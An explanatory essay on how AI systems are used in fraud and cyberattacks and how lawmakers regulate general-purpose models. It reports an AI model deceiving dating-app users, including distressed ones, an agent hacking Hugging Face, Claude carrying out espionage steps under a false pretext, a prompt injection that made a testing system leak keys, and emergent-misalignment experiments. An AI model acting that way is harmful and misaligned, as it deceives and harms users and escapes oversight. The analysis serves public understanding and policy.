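Most people ignore any given scam, so a fraudster has to find the few who won't. An advertising recommender finds them by showing ads to the people most likely to click, because it treats a click on a fake investment the same as a click on a pair of shoes.

*Meta is earning a fortune on a deluge of fraudulent ads, documents show*, a November 2025 Reuters report by Jeff Horwitz, describes internal Meta documents. In late 2024, Meta projected that adverts for scams and banned goods would bring in about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion. Its staff estimated that its platforms showed users 15 billion "higher risk" scam adverts a day, which had clear signs of fraud, and that these brought in about $7 billion a year. People who clicked on one were likely to see more, because Meta personalises adverts.

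According to the documents, Meta banned an advertiser only if its software put the probability of fraud at 95% or more. It charged suspected advertisers below that threshold higher prices to discourage them. The threshold protects honest businesses but leaves users considerably more exposed to fraud. If the software correctly gives each of 1,000 advertisers an 80% chance of being fraudulent, a 95% threshold lets all 800 fraudsters keep advertising to avoid banning 200 honest firms.

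Meta's spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents gave a selective view of the company's approach. He said the 10% estimate was rough and too inclusive because it counted many legitimate adverts, but he did not give a corrected figure. He also said that user reports of scam adverts had fallen by 58% in 18 months and that Meta had removed more than 134 million scam adverts in 2025.

The $16 billion and the $7 billion both measure what advertisers paid, not what victims lost. Fraudsters presumably expect to make more from an advert than it costs them, so victims probably lost more to the adverts that were actually fraudulent than Meta earned from them. But nobody outside the company can say how many of the adverts were fraudulent.

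The recommender finds the audience for a scam but does not make the scam more convincing. It works equally well for an advert made by hand.

### The Arup video call

Synthesis systems, by contrast, help criminals impersonate people. In January 2024, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message about a secret transaction, apparently from the company's chief financial officer in Britain. The employee was suspicious at first, but then joined a video call with people who looked and sounded like the officer and other colleagues, all of whom were fake. The employee made 15 transfers totalling about HK$200 million (US$25.6 million) to five bank accounts, and discovered the fraud only after checking with head office.

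Hong Kong police said the fraudsters had prepared the fakes in advance from public recordings. The figures on the screen asked the employee to introduce himself and gave him instructions, but did not really converse with him, and the meeting ended abruptly. Other messages and calls followed, and people still had to carry out the rest of the fraud.

The generator helped the fraudsters overcome one of the employee's doubts at the right moment, which mattered a great deal because the employee could authorise enormous payments. But a single unexpected question might have exposed them. With a talking language model, they could have answered it.

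A loss of $25 million is unusually large for fraud. According to its latest annual report, the FBI's complaint centre recorded more than 22,000 complaints related to AI in 2025, with losses of about $893 million. These made up roughly 2% of all complaints and 4% of the nearly $21 billion in total losses.

The true share could be much higher. Victims can report AI only if they notice it, and experiments with cloned voices suggest that many would not. Someone who loses money to a well-written email cannot tell whether a model wrote it. Some reports may also overstate the role of AI, for example if a victim mentions it because the fraudster claimed to have an AI trading program. The figures show that AI-related fraud is already costly, but not how much of it would have happened without AI.

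### The dating-app fraud of April 2026

Arup's fraudsters needed only one convincing meeting, but a China-based app studio needed millions of convincing messages and used a general-purpose model to produce them. Anthropic found that the studio ran more than 20 dating apps for users in the United States and advertised them as fully human. About three-quarters of the profiles in the apps' feeds were of invented people. After a limited number of messages, users had to buy more with in-app coins.

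| Who or what | Its share of the work |
|---|---|
| Claude | Helped to build the apps, and held the invented people's conversations |
| A small model from another company | Suggested replies for the hired workers, rated the attractiveness of faces, and checked photographs and voices |
| An image-editing model | Made profile pictures |
| Hired people | Took live video calls and followed users on social media |

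In two weeks, Claude posed as more than 4,700 invented people and sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 users. On average, that is about 500 messages per persona and at most 94 per user. At 30 seconds per message, human writers would need nearly 20,000 hours to write them all, which is about 250 people working full time for two weeks.

The studio hired people mainly to make the apps seem authentic. A user who had seen one real person on a video call would be less likely to suspect the others. These workers wrote little themselves. The small model offered three replies, the worker tapped one, and the studio paid for each message.

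A scripted chatbot could have opened thousands of conversations, but it would have failed as soon as users began to talk about their own lives, such as a sick dog or a job in shipping. Claude could respond to any of this in character while moving each conversation through a fixed series of stages. It also deflected requests for photographs and calls, which it could not satisfy. Because the model was general-purpose, the studio had also been able to use it to help write the apps' software.

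The rest of the operation did not need a general-purpose model. Cheaper or more specialised software made the pictures and the suggested replies, and people did the remaining work. The studio also controlled the feed, so it did not need to manipulate another company's recommender into showing its fake profiles.

Claude's safeguards failed here partly because each conversation looked like ordinary role play. The model had instructions never to reveal that it was automated, but no single exchange showed that users were paying or that the apps had promised them real people. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, including some in which users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, the model stayed in character even though its reasoning identified the harm.

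Anthropic does not say how much the users paid. Each probably lost far less money than someone whose savings are taken in a romance scam, but being deceived for weeks while ill is a harm beyond the money lost.

### When people decide and AI executes

In the dating apps, the model wrote most of the messages. Language models also do a growing share of the work of breaking into computers.

Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for misuse of this kind and compared their activity with MITRE ATT&CK, the public catalogue of attackers' methods. The catalogue divides an attack into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network or taking data out of it, each with many techniques. Together, the accounts covered all 14 tactics. The median account used 16 techniques, whereas a program that only guesses passwords would use one or two. The share of accounts that Anthropic rated medium risk or higher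 rose from 33% to 56% over the study period.

That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because the sample contains only people whom Anthropic caught and chose to ban. If 33 of every 100 abusers are always serious, but the company's attention shifts and it begins to miss 60% of the minor ones, it would catch about 27 minor abusers for every 33 serious ones. The serious share would rise to 55% even though people's behavior had not changed. The breadth of techniques is harder to explain by how the sample was selected, although using a technique does not mean succeeding with it.

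In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. MSSP Alert's *Google: Threat Groups Will Accelerate Their Use of AI in 2026* summarises Anthropic's findings. The group tried to break into about 30 organisations around the world and succeeded in a few cases. AI agents running on Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, and people intervened at four to six critical points in each attack.

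The operators decided which organisations to target, when the agents could move from examining a network to breaking into it, and which data to take. Claude carried out the steps in between. The operators had told it that it was doing legitimate security testing, and had divided the work into tasks that seemed harmless on their own. Claude sometimes reported login details that did not work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the operators had to check its results before relying on them.

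At four to six human decisions per target, the campaign against thirty targets required about 120 to 180 decisions. If the operators' time had been the only limit, automating 80% to 90% of the work would have let the same team attempt five to ten times as many attacks. The real gain was probably smaller, because someone had to check the false reports. The percentages are Anthropic's estimates, and some security researchers complained that the company had published too little technical evidence for others to verify its account.

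Anthropic now says this way of working has spread to every class of attacker it investigates, from state services to lone individuals. In one case from its September 2026 report, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters took login tokens belonging to more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work. Another operation, whose members included two undergraduates from a university in Hunan, targeted roughly 50 organisations. Its agents kept looking for software flaws while their owners were away. People still generally set the targets and reviewed what the agents stole.

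In November 2026, Google reported an operation in which the attack itself ran without even those interventions. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system run by several AI agents. It watched for security updates to widely used software, worked out which flaws they repaired, and attacked websites that had not yet installed them. Stolen data suggested that it had targeted French media, entertainment and education sites. Google's analysts believe it is the first attack with no human involved at any stage of the intrusion.

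People had still built the system and pointed it at the internet, so they remained responsible for the decision to attack. But they no longer had to approve each break-in, so the number of victims did not depend on how many decisions they had time to make. The drawback for the attackers was that these tools give up stealth for speed and leave plenty of traces for investigators.

### How much AI adds to crime

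Cases like these are unusual. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had mostly seen criminals use AI to speed up old methods. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals used it to run them. The number of uses doesn't measure the consequences, though, because one fraudster can write to thousands of people.

A large test by the UK AI Security Institute also points to modest effects. Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, asked 14 language models for help with romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of chief executives. Police and policy experts helped design the scenarios. Each test had 12 fixed questions covering six stages of the crime, from planning to reaching more victims. The researchers stated the criminal purpose openly in some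 tests and disguised it in others, for instance as research for a security presentation.

Another language model graded each of the 20,088 answers from 1 to 6 on two scales. One measured whether a criminal could use the answer immediately, and the other whether it went beyond what a web search would provide. On the first scale, 88.5% of the answers scored 1 or 2, meaning they were refusals or generalities, and only 5.6% contained ready-to-use material. On the second, 67.5% did no better than basic search results.

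Safeguards explain part of this result. Among models retrained to remove their safeguards, the ready-to-use share was four times as high, at 22.5%. Disguised questions also got more help than openly criminal ones. A criminal who downloads a retrained model or disguises their requests can therefore expect more help than the average suggests, although most answers would still be of little use.

Mai and colleagues measured information, but the dating-app studio's owners already knew how to deceive people. They needed someone to write 2.36 million messages, and advice could not have replaced that labour. The espionage group probably also knew how to break into networks. The test would have given both a low score for uplift even though the model did most of their work.

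The testers also used fixed questions, so they could not follow up a promising answer as a real fraudster would. The researchers judged that the models they tested could not carry out such crimes autonomously, which is no longer a safe assumption about current models. The finding is still good evidence that asking an ordinary chatbot how to commit fraud is not very useful, but we can infer little from it about agents.

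Google has described the threat much more dramatically. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) announced a "new operational phase of AI abuse" in November, because attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI to change its behaviour while running. Six months later, the *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described a transition to "industrial-scale" use, and the report on the automated attack called it a critical inflection point. Google's wording deserves some scepticism, because the company has reported three turning points in about a year and also sells security services.

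CyberInsider reports that in September a single criminal used several AI agents to build and launch a large theft of login details in less than six hours. According to Otto, Google also counted 22 flaws in August 2026 that attackers had exploited before the software's maker knew of them, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Better detection could account for some of the increase. More attempts also do not always mean more successes. According to the same report, hundreds of supposed attack programs appeared within days after the makers of the programming language PHP repaired two flaws in October, but most of them did not work.

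Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) sees more attacks than any one AI company does. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports that the NCSC helped with 337 incidents in the year to August 2026 and rated 80 of them nationally significant. The NCSC's previous review counted 429 and 204. The fall may partly reflect changes in reporting or classification, but it is hard to reconcile with a large number of successful AI attacks. Most successful attackers still used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and known flaws. At large organisations, 88% of incidents began in one of four ways.

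Martin (2026) noted in September, in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, that software makers had been issuing fixes at a record rate, but that nobody had yet seen a comparable rise in attacks. One reason may be that defenders are also using AI to find flaws. Another may be delay, because attackers need time to adopt new tools and victims need time to notice a theft.

The NCSC considers it highly likely that criminals will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on Britain's critical infrastructure by 2028. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, expects a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents within months. The Straits Times' *UK must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* (2026) reports that he attributes this rise to old weaknesses rather than new kinds of attack. Organisations have tolerated flaws for decades because few attackers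 had the time to look for them all.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, gives a reason to think attackers will benefit first. An attacker either gets in or does not, so an AI agent can tell whether an attack has worked and keep trying until one does. Defenders have no such clear test, and although a failed attack does the attacker little harm, a mistaken repair can shut down the system it was supposed to protect, so a person has to approve each repair. This argument applies best to decisions about live systems. Defenders can still use agents to search their own software for flaws, where success is as easy to check as it is for an attacker.

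Most of the crimes therefore still fit OpenAI's description of old methods with AI added, but AI's share of the work has changed. In 2025 it was reasonable to imagine a criminal asking a chatbot for help with one step, whereas in some cases from 2026 agents carried out nearly all the steps. There is good evidence that AI has increased the number of attempts, but little so far that total losses have risen as a result.

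### AI systems as targets

A criminal running agents at this scale has to pay for them and risks losing the account if the developer notices. Stealing someone else's access avoids both problems. Anthropic points out that a thief can sell a stolen key or use it for free computing power, and that the key also hides the thief, because the activity appears to come from its owner. In one intrusion, ShinyHunters affiliates found a victim's key to an AI model and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign against European political parties using only stolen keys.

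Demand for such access seems to be growing. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* cites Google's finding that underground prices for compromised AI accounts and developers' login details more than doubled in 2026.

Some thieves have begun to specialise in stealing access to AI models. One Russian-speaking criminal, who had previously stolen data from hotel-booking companies, hid malicious instructions in material that an AI company's automated testing system would read. The instructions caused the system to reveal the company's keys to several providers' models. The criminal then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days to reach an unreleased Claude model, but failed. Another group sold discounted access to Claude but gave customers a different model. Its software also stole the customers' real Claude logins to sell to other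 resellers.

Stolen access to a language model is more useful to a thief than stolen access to a narrow system. A thief can use a stolen access key for a language model to plan the next break-in, write the software for it and draft the ransom note, while a key for a voice generator only lets the thief make voices.

Thieves can also hijack an AI tool for the access it has inside a company. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking operation, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism reported that Binance's own investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

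How much the AI mattered is in dispute. Ori Segal, a security executive, argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026) that the only new element was the AI tool, which belonged to the victim, Binance, and that the other steps needed no AI.

The hackers' record supports him to a point, because it shows they could carry out enormous thefts by older means. In February 2025, the FBI blamed TraderTraitor for stealing about $1.5 billion from another exchange, Bybit, and no AI tool is known to have been hijacked in that theft. North Korean hackers also used fake job offers for years before language models could have helped write them.

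But a new step can be essential even when every other step is old. If the hijacked tool gave the thieves access they could not have obtained otherwise, the theft depended on it as much as on the interviews. If they could have used an employee's stolen password instead, the tool made little difference. Binance would have to establish which was true before it could know whether restricting its AI tools would have prevented the loss.

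## Testing and regulating a system without a fixed use

A company that buys an AI system for one job can check beforehand whether it does that job and how a dishonest person could misuse it. The developer of a language model has no single job to test for, because users choose the tasks after release. This weakens the usual tests, and lawmakers disagree about whether to regulate the model or its uses.

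### What a test needs

Wang and colleagues name three properties that make a narrow system testable. Evaluators know what the system is supposed to do, they know what inputs it will receive, and other evaluators can repeat their work.

The bank's loan model has all three. Suppose the bank holds back 10,000 old loans and the model predicts 9,000 of them correctly. Its accuracy is 90%, with a margin of sampling error of about 0.6 percentage points either way. A regulator who runs the same model on the same file gets the same figure, and can also check for discrimination, for example by comparing how often the model turns down men and women who repaid.

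Such tests don't make a narrow system secure, because an attacker's inputs don't have to look like the old data. But a tester can usually list what a narrow system is able to do. If a support assistant has six functions, a tester can try each one as the account's owner, another customer, a locked-out owner and a stranger, for a total of 24 cases. One of them would have been a stranger supplying a new email address, which is how Instagram users lost their accounts.

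A language model has no single target task to test. It was trained to predict the next token, which nobody cares about for its own sake, so evaluators test general abilities, such as reasoning, with standard sets of questions called benchmarks. Wang and colleagues call the link between these scores and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous", because the questions seldom resemble what people use the models for. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of research on the limits of benchmarks, adds that no benchmark is neutral, because somebody has to decide what is worth measuring. It also notes that benchmarks will help determine which models count as most risky under the EU's AI Act.

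Fairness is hard to measure in a system without a fixed use. Raman, Shen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* that researchers disagree about how to define fairness but broadly agree that it depends on the context. A lender can compare approval rates between groups, but there is no equivalent figure for a model that both screens job applicants and writes bedtime stories. Raman and colleagues argue that researchers cannot prescribe what a fair result is for such a model, but can specify the processes that the people and organisations involved should follow.

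The range of possible requests is also too large to test in full. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive about 10⁹⁴ different requests of just 20 tokens. Nearly all are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to try, so testers have to take a sample. If a model refuses all of 10,000 dangerous requests, its failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000. That estimate applies only to requests like those in the sample, and someone looking for a failure will choose requests deliberately rather than at random.

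Test results are also harder to reproduce. Developers and customers change a model's behaviour with further training, different instructions and added tools, and Wang and colleagues describe the effects as variable and unpredictable. Two teams can therefore test the same model correctly and get different results. The UK AI Security Institute allowed for this when it described its hacking result as a lower bound.

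Wang and colleagues conclude that evaluating a model apart from its use cannot adequately reveal concrete harms. Their example is SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm, but that depends largely on who uses the model and how.

This seems too pessimistic about dangers that testers can name in advance. Breaking into a practice network and growing a harmless virus in a laboratory are both specific tasks, and experiments on both produced useful results about general-purpose models. But testers can't show that they have thought of every danger, and a clean result on ten of them is little evidence about another.

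### Training on one bad habit

Experiments since 2025 suggest that training a general-purpose model further on a single job can change its behaviour far outside that job. Specialising a model in this way may therefore not remove the difficulty that its breadth creates.

In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for coding help and the assistant supplied code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On a selected set of these questions, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none.

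Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had openly asked for it, for instance for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to produce the result. The model seems to have learned something about the kind of assistant that would give a trusting user flawed code without telling them, and to have applied it in other situations.

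Later work found the same effect with other training data. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recklessness in extreme sports, and got misaligned answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) traced the behaviour partly to internal patterns that resemble a "toxic persona", and found that training on a few hundred good examples could largely reverse it.

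These researchers chose harmful training data on purpose, and the rates varied a lot between models and questions. A restaurant that trains a chatbot on polite conversations with customers has little reason to expect it to become malicious. But the experiments show that training a model on one narrow subject can change how it behaves on others. Anyone who adapts a language model to one job should therefore test it on other subjects too, because a test of the job alone would have missed nearly everything these researchers found.

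### Honest and dishonest users ask for the same things

Misuse adds a difficulty that better tests would not remove, because a harmful request can be identical to a legitimate one. A courier and a fraudster could both ask a model to translate "Your parcel is waiting, please confirm your address" into Polish, and the correct answer would be the same. A program that logs in to two hundred computers and copies their files could be a backup system or a tool for theft. A developer asked to repair it can't tell which from the code, because that depends on who owns the computers.

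Narrow systems have this problem too, but often only one fact needs checking. A voice-cloning company can ask the speaker to read a random sentence aloud as proof of consent. A refund agent can look up whether the order belongs to the customer. For a general-purpose language model, the relevant fact changes with every task, and the model usually can't look it up.

The developer therefore has to weigh one group of users against another. Let *p* be the chance that a request comes from an abuser, *D* the extra damage that an answer would let the abuser do, and *B* the value of an answer to an honest user. Refusing is better when

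*p* × *D* > (1 − *p*) × *B*

Suppose one translation request in 1,000 comes from a fraudster who would gain $5,000 from it, and honest users value a translation at $10. The expected harm is $5 per request and the expected benefit is $9.99, so the model should translate. Now suppose a question about a dangerous virus could contribute to $1 billion of damage. Even if only one person in a million who asks it is malicious, the expected harm is $1,000 per request. The model should then refuse, even though it will disappoint 999,999 honest people for each abuser it stops.

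Although nobody knows *p* or *D* precisely, the inequality explains why developers answer most dual-use requests but add strict safeguards in biology, where they could not rule out serious harm. Refusals and filters act on an estimate of *p* based on the text, while identity checks and account monitoring add information about the person.

| Safeguard | What it can see | What it misses | What it costs honest users |
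|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The current conversation | Who is asking, and what they do elsewhere | Failed requests, mostly for people whose work involves dangerous subjects |
| Filter, a separate program that checks requests and answers | The text of one exchange or conversation | The purpose behind ordinary text | False alarms across a whole subject, and sometimes a delay |
| Identity check | Who holds the account, and perhaps where they work | What that person will do with the answer | Paperwork, waiting and lost anonymity |
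| Account monitoring | Patterns over weeks and across linked accounts | Work done with other tools | Stored conversations, and an occasional mistaken ban |

Refusals are immediate and take few resources, and the model can use the details of a conversation to make fine distinctions, such as explaining how a type of malware works but declining to write any. A filter is cruder, but its developer can adjust it in an afternoon without retraining the model, and can make it strict on one subject only. Either may wrongly block a nurse's question about lethal doses.

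An identity check can make it acceptable to give an answer that would otherwise be too risky. In the virus example, suppose verified laboratory staff are a thousand times less likely to be malicious than the public. The expected harm of answering them falls from $1,000 to $1, well below the $10 benefit. OpenAI uses this approach when it gives approved users a more permissive version of GPT-6.2 Astra. The approach disadvantages people who have a good reason to ask but no institution to vouch for them, such as independent security researchers and students in countries the developer does not serve.

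Account monitoring is the only one of these that can catch a scheme in which each request looks innocent. No single message revealed the dating-app fraud, but thousands of invented people on linked accounts looked very different from a hobbyist's role play. But monitoring often works too late to prevent the first harm, which is a minor problem with spam but a serious one with a weapon. It also requires the developer to store conversations, which a thief could steal.

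A developer needs several of these safeguards because they fail in different ways. But once people download a model and run it on their own computers, the developer can no longer filter their requests, identify them or monitor their use.

### Rules for uses or rules for models

Wang and colleagues argue that the law should mostly regulate what people do with AI and the results, whatever the technology. A model that writes children's stories, drafts contracts and repairs software raises separate worries about unsuitable content, confidentiality and security flaws. A rule for the model has to leave out the details that make each use risky, so it can cover only technical properties such as size and computing power. Rules based on these properties are "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

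Such rules can also push companies towards a different technology with the same dangers. Wang and colleagues give the example of the EU's law on genetically modified crops, which targeted recombinant DNA, a method of inserting chosen genes. Seed producers turned instead to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. These methods could still produce commercially useful traits, and their risks may be as great or greater.

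Blame is also harder to assign when a general-purpose model causes harm. The law normally holds people responsible only for harm they could foresee, so a telephone company isn't normally liable for a robbery planned by phone. The developer and customer of a narrow system generally both know what it is for, but a language model's developer can't foresee most of its uses. If a contractor adapts the model and a shop then builds it into a chatbot, a court may be unable to tell whether the original model or the later changes caused a failure, and therefore who is at fault.

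All this works well for banks, employers and hospitals, which have licences and reputations to lose, but much less well against misuse. Fraud and extortion are already crimes, and people who commit them will not comply with an extra rule about AI. The AI Act, for example, lists systems intended to influence how people vote among its high-risk uses, but the organisers of a covert propaganda network are very unlikely to file the required documents. The developer, by contrast, receives every request to a model it hosts and can refuse before any harm occurs. A regulator can also realistically supervise the leading developers, because there are only a few of them.

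Wang and colleagues accept part of this. They agree that the few large developers have great influence and should not escape responsibility. They would allow rules based on technical features only if rules on use are impractical, the benefits exceed the harm, and the risk is severe, plausible and due to the technology. They think catastrophic risks, such as biological weapons, may qualify. A rule requiring image generators to block sexual images of real people may also qualify, because the harm is immediate, easy to cause and hard to undo.

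The disagreement is therefore about how many kinds of misuse meet the first condition. Wang and colleagues offer a good way to find out, which is to trace the steps from intention to harm and see who else could interrupt them. Someone making a biological weapon needs materials and equipment, so the law can require suppliers to screen orders and laboratories to hold licences. A fraudster needs a bank account and often an advert. A network intruder may need only a computer, and an abuser who generates a sexual image has already taken most of the steps towards the harm. The case for putting duties on developers is strongest for these last two, where few other people could intervene.

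### How the law divides the work

The EU's AI Act uses both approaches. Its rules on uses cover a list of sensitive purposes, including credit scoring, hiring, marking exams and policing. The bank's loan model falls under them because of its purpose, however simple its technology. The bank will have to manage the model's risks, keep records and let people oversee the model's decisions. An organisation that changes a system's purpose can take on the legal duties of the system's provider.

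These duties are not yet in force. From 2 December 2027, some organisations will also have to assess a listed system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). The European Commission is still collecting comments on the form they will have to fill in.

The rules for general-purpose models start with the developer. Every provider must document its model and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open models. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the law presumes that the model poses a systemic risk. The provider can dispute that presumption, and the Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, including by simulating attacks, reduce the risks they find, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. LawAI's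 *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warns that the reporting duty depends entirely on what counts as a "serious incident".

Companies that adapt someone else's model mostly escape these duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, they become the provider of a new model only if their changes use more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. That spares small businesses a lot of work. But training GPT-4o on 6,000 short programs, which takes a tiny fraction of that computing power, was enough to make it give hostile answers on unrelated subjects.

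The Commission has been able to enforce the model rules since 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the 3% limit sets the maximum fine for any company with a turnover above €500 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

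Its first real test concerns malfunctions rather than misuse. In July, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The Commission has since asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many such incidents occurred, where they affected the EU and what the companies changed afterwards. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that formal investigations of both companies could open that month.

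Enforcement will depend partly on whether officials can check providers' answers. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, gives the size of the unit that evaluates models. Uuk also describes an open letter in which three civil-society groups complain that the most demanding duties rest on providers' own declarations and ask the EU to build the capacity to verify providers' computing power and test results.

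Other systems fall under different rules, as the EU's main provisions show.

| System | Main EU rules | What brings them into play |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose language model | AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Generality, then computing power or a Commission decision |
| Recommender system | Digital Services Act | The platform's size |
| Synthesis system | AI Act, duty to mark synthetic content and ban on nudification | The kind of output |
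| Customer-service system | AI Act, duty to tell people they are dealing with AI; consumer and data-protection law | Contact with the public, and the data it handles |
| Loan model | AI Act, rules for listed uses | The purpose |

The Digital Services Act regulates recommenders through the platforms that operate them. Platforms must explain the main criteria their recommenders use. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one feed not based on profiling. Every year, they must assess whether their systems create risks to, for example, elections and children's wellbeing, and they must reduce those risks. An outside auditor checks their compliance, and the European Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The Commission has investigated TikTok under the Act over the Romanian election and over addictive design.

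The approach suits recommender systems because one company controls the ranking and has all the data. The same law is less suited to chatbots. Wang and colleagues mention a dispute between the United States and the EU over whether the law should apply to American providers of language models.

Laws on intimate deepfakes apply at different stages of the abuse. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and since May 2026 platforms have had to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Britain has made it an offence to create such an image of an adult, even if nobody shares it. The EU's December ban targets the tools used to make these images.

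Each of these laws covers cases the others miss. A takedown law helps victims who know about an image, no matter who made it or with what software. A law against creating such images lets the police act earlier, if they can find the culprit. A ban on the tools can prevent images from being made at all, but most of the popular nudification websites were still accessible when the EU's ban began, so that ban will do little without enforcement against companies outside the EU.

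### Counting operations

Several laws use computing power to decide which models deserve the strictest rules. The appeal is that a developer can estimate it before training begins. For a standard language model, the number of operations is roughly

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *T*

where *N* is the number of weights and *T* the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the EU's line. A fifth more data would put it over, and would probably make it only slightly more capable.

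California set its threshold ten times higher. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026 to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish information about each new model of that size, and the largest companies must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York and Illinois have passed laws on similar subjects, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 53 is narrower than the bill the governor vetoed. According to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026), SB 53 did not cover the hack of Hugging Face. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, considers that omission a mistake.

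On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published figures that cast doubt on California's threshold. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*. Kaplan attributes this to rapid improvement in training methods. backslashN (2026) notes in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, that the count includes the later stages of training as well as pre-training.

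A threshold meant to identify the most advanced models therefore misses many of them. Anthropic may still fall under the law because of its other models. In the same discussion, Vladimir Nesov points out that "most" does not rule out that the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, exceeded the threshold. But a competitor that stayed just below the threshold could release a model as good as most Claude models without being covered by the law.

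The EU's lower threshold works better for now, since a model can be well under 10²⁶ operations and still above 10²⁵, but it may not for long. If the computing power needed to reach a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, one that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take fewer than 10²⁵ in a little over two years. Wang and colleagues note that even supporters of such thresholds expect them to go out of date.

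Lowering the threshold also has a drawback. On 30 November David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected to a proposed American threshold of 10²⁵ FLOPs because it could burden smaller developers and so favour the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reports his argument that the threshold is about 100 times below leading models. Kaplan's figures weaken that argument, because many leading models are less than ten times above the threshold. The worry about small companies remains reasonable, but exempting them is safe only if less computing power means less danger.

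A model's size is often a poor guide to how much harm its misuse could do. The model that proposed 40,000 toxic molecules in a few hours was a narrow tool from before ChatGPT, and it was far too small to reach any of these thresholds. A typical voice cloner is also far too small. A distilled model can acquire much of a larger model's skill at a small fraction of the cost.

Regulators could measure something closer to ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pre-training loss, the average penalty for wrong predictions. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool but points out that it doesn't account for reinforcement learning, which comes later. Radar Digital reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored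 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored much lower, 137 against 149. A limit on loss alone might lead developers to do more reinforcement learning.

Anthropic would rather have outside evaluators examine the finished model's abilities, whether it can escape monitoring, and how much AI contributed to building its successors. These evaluations are closer to what regulators want to know, but they bring back all the difficulties of testing, and the results arrive only after the developer has trained the model. Computing power is a poor measure of danger, but it is known early and is hard to dispute. It makes sense for regulators to use it to decide which developers must submit to tests, with a power to add others, and then to use the test results to decide what safeguards those developers need.
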